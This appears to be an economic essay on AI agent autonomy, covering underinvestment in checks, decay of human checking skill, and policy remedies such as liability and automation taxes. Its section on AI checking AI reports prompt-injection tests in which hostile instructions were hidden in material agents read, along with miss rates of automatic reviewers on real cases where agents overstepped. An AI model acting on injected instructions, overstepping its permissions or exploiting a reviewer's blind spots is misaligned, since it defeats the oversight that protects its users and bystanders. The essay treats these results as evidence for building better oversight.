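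A company will run AI agents with too few checks if it keeps the savings and other people bear most of the harm. Catalini and colleagues assume that a company decides how much to spend on checks by weighing their cost against the harm it has to pay for. Under that assumption, a company that pays for none of the harm spends only the minimum on checks.

They also point out that one company's checks can help others. Suppose it would cost the shop $50,000 to discover that a popular agent mishandles wholesale accounts. The shop would save only $20,000 by knowing this, but 99 other users might save $5,000 each. The discovery would be worth $515,000 in total, but no single company would pay for it.

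The formula for the cost of checking is questionable. It makes the cost proportional to the time before the outcome appears, but a clerk can check a refund in two minutes even if the customer complains a month later. Catalini and colleagues reply that the checker remains responsible during the wait. That reply fits an investor who is responsible for a decision for years, but not a developer responding to a permission prompt. The model also treats checked work as sound, although Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

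### Losing the people who could check

The model's checkers gain experience by doing routine work, which is the work that agents take over first. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version, experience settles at

S = (m + p) ÷ d

where m is the share of time people spend on routine work, p is the share they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If people spend half their time on routine work, do no simulated practice and lose 5% of their experience a year, S is 10. If automation cuts routine work to a fifth of their time, S eventually falls to 4, and every check costs two and a half times as much.

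With these numbers, half of the decline takes about 14 years, so a company that plans a year or two ahead would barely notice it. An employer that trains juniors also risks losing them to a rival that benefits from the training without paying for it. Juniors could cover the cost of training by accepting lower pay, but many can't afford to, so a market failure is plausible.

The evidence so far is about jobs rather than skill at checking work. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaces work, which fits the theory. But nobody yet knows whether these occupations will lack competent checkers in ten years.

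A more reliable agent might make the problem worse. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues. If people learn only by dealing with the AI's failures, the share of cases they must work on to keep their skill is

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the skill gained from a failure, and γ is the skill lost on each case that people leave to the AI. If γ is 2% of φ, people have to work on half of all cases when the AI fails 2% of the time, and on two thirds when it fails 1% of the time.

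The paradox holds as long as people learn less from checking a correct answer than from diagnosing a failure, but it can become too small to matter. If people learn half as much from a correct answer as from a failure, they need to work on only about 4% of cases in this example, at either failure rate. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much people learn from checking correct answers, which an employer could test.

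Reliable agents also make it harder to pay people to check carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) builds on work by Bastani and Cachon and shows that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of motivating any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose a careful check costs a clerk $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct result by only 1.6 percentage points. To make the effort worthwhile, the shop would have to pay a $62.50 bonus for each correct result, and nearly every refund would earn one.

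The shop could instead plant errors in 5% of cases and pay $25 for each one the clerk catches. A clerk who catches 80% of them would earn an average of $1 per case, enough to cover the effort. High pay for checkers therefore results partly from how their contracts are designed, and a company that designs better ones keeps the benefit.

### Whether AI can check AI

Automatic reviewers are the biggest challenge to the model, because they make the cost of checking fall with the price of computing. Catalini and colleagues accept this but think it creates false confidence. If the agent and its checker come from the same kind of AI model, they may share blind spots, so the company counts more work as checked while errors accumulate. The model represents this with a penalty much greater than 1, a value Catalini and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

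One way to test whether an automatic reviewer shares an agent's blind spots is to compare how often it misses the agent's own errors with how often it misses planted ones. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed 11% of planted commands and 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The miss rate was about 1.5 times as high for the real cases, which is some support for shared blind spots, but the reviewer still caught most of them. This ratio may be too high or too low because there were only 52 real cases, they involved different kinds of harm, and the reviewer changed between the tests.

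In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid hostile instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, but 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review. A reviewer from the same company as the agent therefore seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it.

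A separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found more weaknesses. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the reviewer. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, which suggests developers can fix at least some of these weaknesses.

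Human checks aren't independent of automatic ones either. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the automatic reviewer missed, probably because some commands were hard for both to recognise. The model's penalty applies only to AI checkers, so it leaves out this overlap.

The doubt about AI checkers is stronger for ambiguous tasks and finished work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes many of the automatic reviewer's misses on ambiguous tasks to file edits it never examines, a gap in coverage rather than a shared blind spot. But AI graders greatly overestimated an agent's success on freelance projects even though they could see the finished work. Catalini and colleagues themselves distinguish work that is easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof, from work whose faults appear years later. A dangerous command is usually closer to the kind that is easy to verify.

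Even if a widely used automatic reviewer is better than a person at every company that uses it, a blind spot in it could cause the simultaneous losses that insurers fear. Each company considers only its own loss when it chooses a reviewer. Using a reviewer from a different developer would reduce the risk, though the two could still have learned from much the same data.

### Why companies may replace too many workers

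Acemoglu and colleagues argue that employers and AI developers both have reasons to neglect tools that make workers more valuable. An employer may want to automate to weaken a union or to reduce workers' rents, which are the pay they earn above what they could get elsewhere.

Suppose a technician earns $60,000 a year because the company depends on their knowledge, but could earn only $45,000 in another job. If an agent can do the same work for $50,000, the company saves $10,000 by switching and the technician loses $15,000. This switch is a market failure because it benefits the company but leaves the two $5,000 worse off in total. If the agent cost $40,000, the company would save $20,000 and the technician would still lose $15,000, so switching would produce a total gain of $5,000 and would not be a market failure.

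Acemoglu and Restrepo found that companies aim automation at work that pays such rents, which lowers workers' earnings. Their finding makes the explanation credible for automation in general, but it doesn't show how often companies choose AI agents that cost more than the labour they replace. Falling computing prices should make that less common.

The argument about developers is less convincing as an example of market failure. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that leading AI companies have built their skills and businesses around automation, and that start-ups follow because they build on the leaders' products or hope to sell to them. They also blame the field's ambition to build machines that exceed all human abilities. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Acemoglu calls this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI".

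If developers are ignoring profitable tools for workers, a rival can make money by building them. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to correct some of these mistakes in time, and they call their view that companies are neglecting such tools an informal assessment. They also mention a simpler explanation, that investing in these tools makes little sense if AI will soon do the whole job. They are sceptical of this, but agents have since improved at freelance projects, which makes that expectation a more reasonable basis for a business plan.

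Taxes are a clearer distortion. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the US tax code burdens companies that hire people much more heavily than those that invest in algorithms to automate work. Brynjolfsson also argues in *The Turing Trap* that American taxes favour capital over labour. Suppose a person's work is worth $100, taxes raise its cost to the employer to $115, and an untaxed agent does the same work for $108. The employer saves $7 by using the agent, but the government loses $15 in revenue, so society pays $8 more for the same work.

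Benchmarks may also influence what developers build. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that research keeps focusing on automation partly because most benchmarks score how accurately an agent completes a task alone. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight separately. A developer who makes an agent easier to supervise may therefore not rise in published rankings.

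This would matter most where buyers rely on rankings because they can't measure an agent's value themselves. Neither paper measures how much benchmarks change developers' decisions. Developers can also publish other tests when it suits them, as Anthropic did when it compared its automatic reviewer with people.

### Gans's question about prices

Gans objects that a case for government action should first identify what the market fails to price. Economists concluded, for example, that fossil fuels were a problem because their price left out the cost of pollution. Gans finds it hard to connect the market failures described by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson to their proposed policies, which he calls a "laundry list".

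*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives one reason the market may favour autonomy too much. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and much of that lost spending would have gone to companies other than the one that laid them off. Each company therefore loses only part of the sales that its layoffs destroy, but it keeps all of the savings from its own automation.

Suppose a company saves $70 by replacing a worker who earns $100 with an AI agent. The worker recovers $30 of the lost income and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten identical companies share that loss, the one that automates loses only $3.50. It gains $66.50 before the cost of fitting the agent into its business, while the industry as a whole gains only $35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that, with a very large number of companies,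 each would automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

This identifies a specific cost, but the baseline model probably overstates it. In that model, automation doesn't change how much companies produce, so when spending falls, buyers get the same goods at lower prices. The model counts the profits and wages that people lose, but not what buyers gain from the lower prices. It also assumes that owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. The argument is stronger if lower spending causes companies to produce less and leaves people unemployed, which the model doesn't include.

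Gans's question has better answers. Companies don't pay for all the harm that agents do to outsiders, they don't receive all the benefit of training juniors, and they pay more tax on labour than on software. Each is a reason to correct that particular problem, whether or not the correction leads to more augmentation. Gans is right to doubt policies that promote a favoured kind of AI when their supporters don't say which problem the policies correct, especially since a tool's effects on workers are hard to predict.

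### What holds autonomy back

Buyers lose money when an agent damages their own business, so they have reason to be cautious, and vendors have reputations to protect. Large companies can also keep approval steps or disable automatic modes.

Anthropic's data from early 2026 are consistent with this. On its public service for developers, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

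Anthropic concludes that people gave agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. It cites METR, a research group that tests AI systems, which estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. Claude Code turns rarely lasted 45 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs.

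The data also don't show that people were too cautious, since an agent that fails half the time on long tasks may well need someone to step in. The 73% is uncertain because a model classified the tool calls without seeing the whole system around them. The data were collected before Anthropic made automatic review the default.

Still, the figures count against the idea that companies rush to give agents as much autonomy as they can. Some companies may even choose too little, for example by keeping an approval step that catches almost no errors because it would look good in court. But buyers' caution mainly protects buyers, and does much less for a stranger whose data an agent leaks or a future employer who can't find an experienced checker.

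### What each remedy would correct

| What companies leave out | Possible remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to customers and outsiders | Liability or compulsory insurance | Some harm is slow or hard to trace |
| The value of training to later employers | Public funding for practice | Practice may not cover unusual cases |
| Tax that employers pay on labour but not on software | Equal tax treatment | Government loses revenue or taxes useful software |
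| Sales that layoffs cost other companies | Tax on automation | Deciding what counts as automation |
| Knowledge about failures that helps other users | Public incident records and tests | Companies may hide their failures |

Liability is the most direct remedy for too little checking because it makes companies willing to spend more on preventing harm. It also lets each company choose how to prevent it, for example by adding a human check, buying a better automatic reviewer or capping the agent's spending. Catalini and colleagues suggest requiring insurance or other financial guarantees for commercial agents above a certain level of autonomy. They acknowledge that private insurers may be unable to cover the most extreme losses, and that insurers need standard incident reports and reliable logs before they can set prices.

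Liability would not stop a company from replacing workers with an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If the company makes that choice because of taxes, the government could cut taxes on employment or raise them on software. Cutting employment taxes avoids making useful software more expensive, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

An automation tax addresses a different problem, the sales that other companies lose when one company replaces its workers. In an example with ten companies, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would set the tax at $31.50 per replaced worker, equal to the other companies' share of the lost sales. They find that a universal basic income or a tax on capital income would not change the decision to automate. The right automation tax would be much smaller if lower prices offset much of the loss. The tax office would also have to decide how to treat a shop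 where two clerks approve an agent's refunds instead of ten clerks doing the work.

Acemoglu and colleagues want stricter antitrust enforcement among AI developers so that companies with different business models can enter. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, however, more competition among the companies that use AI increases excessive automation, because each company bears a smaller share of the lost sales. These are different markets, so a government could promote competition among AI developers without promoting it among the companies that use AI.

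Acemoglu and colleagues also want workers to have more legal control over the expertise that companies use to train AI. Catalini and colleagues explain why workers can't easily protect this expertise themselves. Each expert gains by selling corrections to an AI developer, since a competitor would otherwise sell them, but together the experts help automate their own work. Ownership rights would strengthen the experts' bargaining position, but could also let them keep prices high by withholding knowledge that would benefit customers. This remedy is therefore easier to defend on grounds of fairness than as a way to fix a market failure.

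Public money suits the training problem better. A government could pay for simulated practice in which trainees look for planted mistakes, much as pilots train for engine failures. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make such simulations cheaper and better, but warn that an agent can learn any task that people can simulate perfectly. Trainees would still need some real cases to practise on.

Governments can also influence AI as customers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that public insurance programmes paid for 43% of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care in 2023. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of American hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly all of them in less than a decade. This shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, though officials may not choose the right one.

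Benchmarks that score collaboration would cost far less. *UpBench* (2025) describes a proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also argues that AI should be tested with people, and that the practical difficulties can be overcome. The coding benchmark by Luo and colleagues requires a person working with an agent to beat the person alone by a set margin. A benchmark meant to guide the choice between designs should also compare the pair with the agent alone, on tasks chosen without regard to whether agents fail at them.

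Such tests need new participants for each model, because people remember the answers. Paying 100 people $200 each would cost $20,000 per model, a small expense for a large developer. But a developer has little reason to publish a test showing that its agent does better alone than with the customers it advertises to, or that it does worse alone. The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, so it could easily pay for independent tests and publish all the results.
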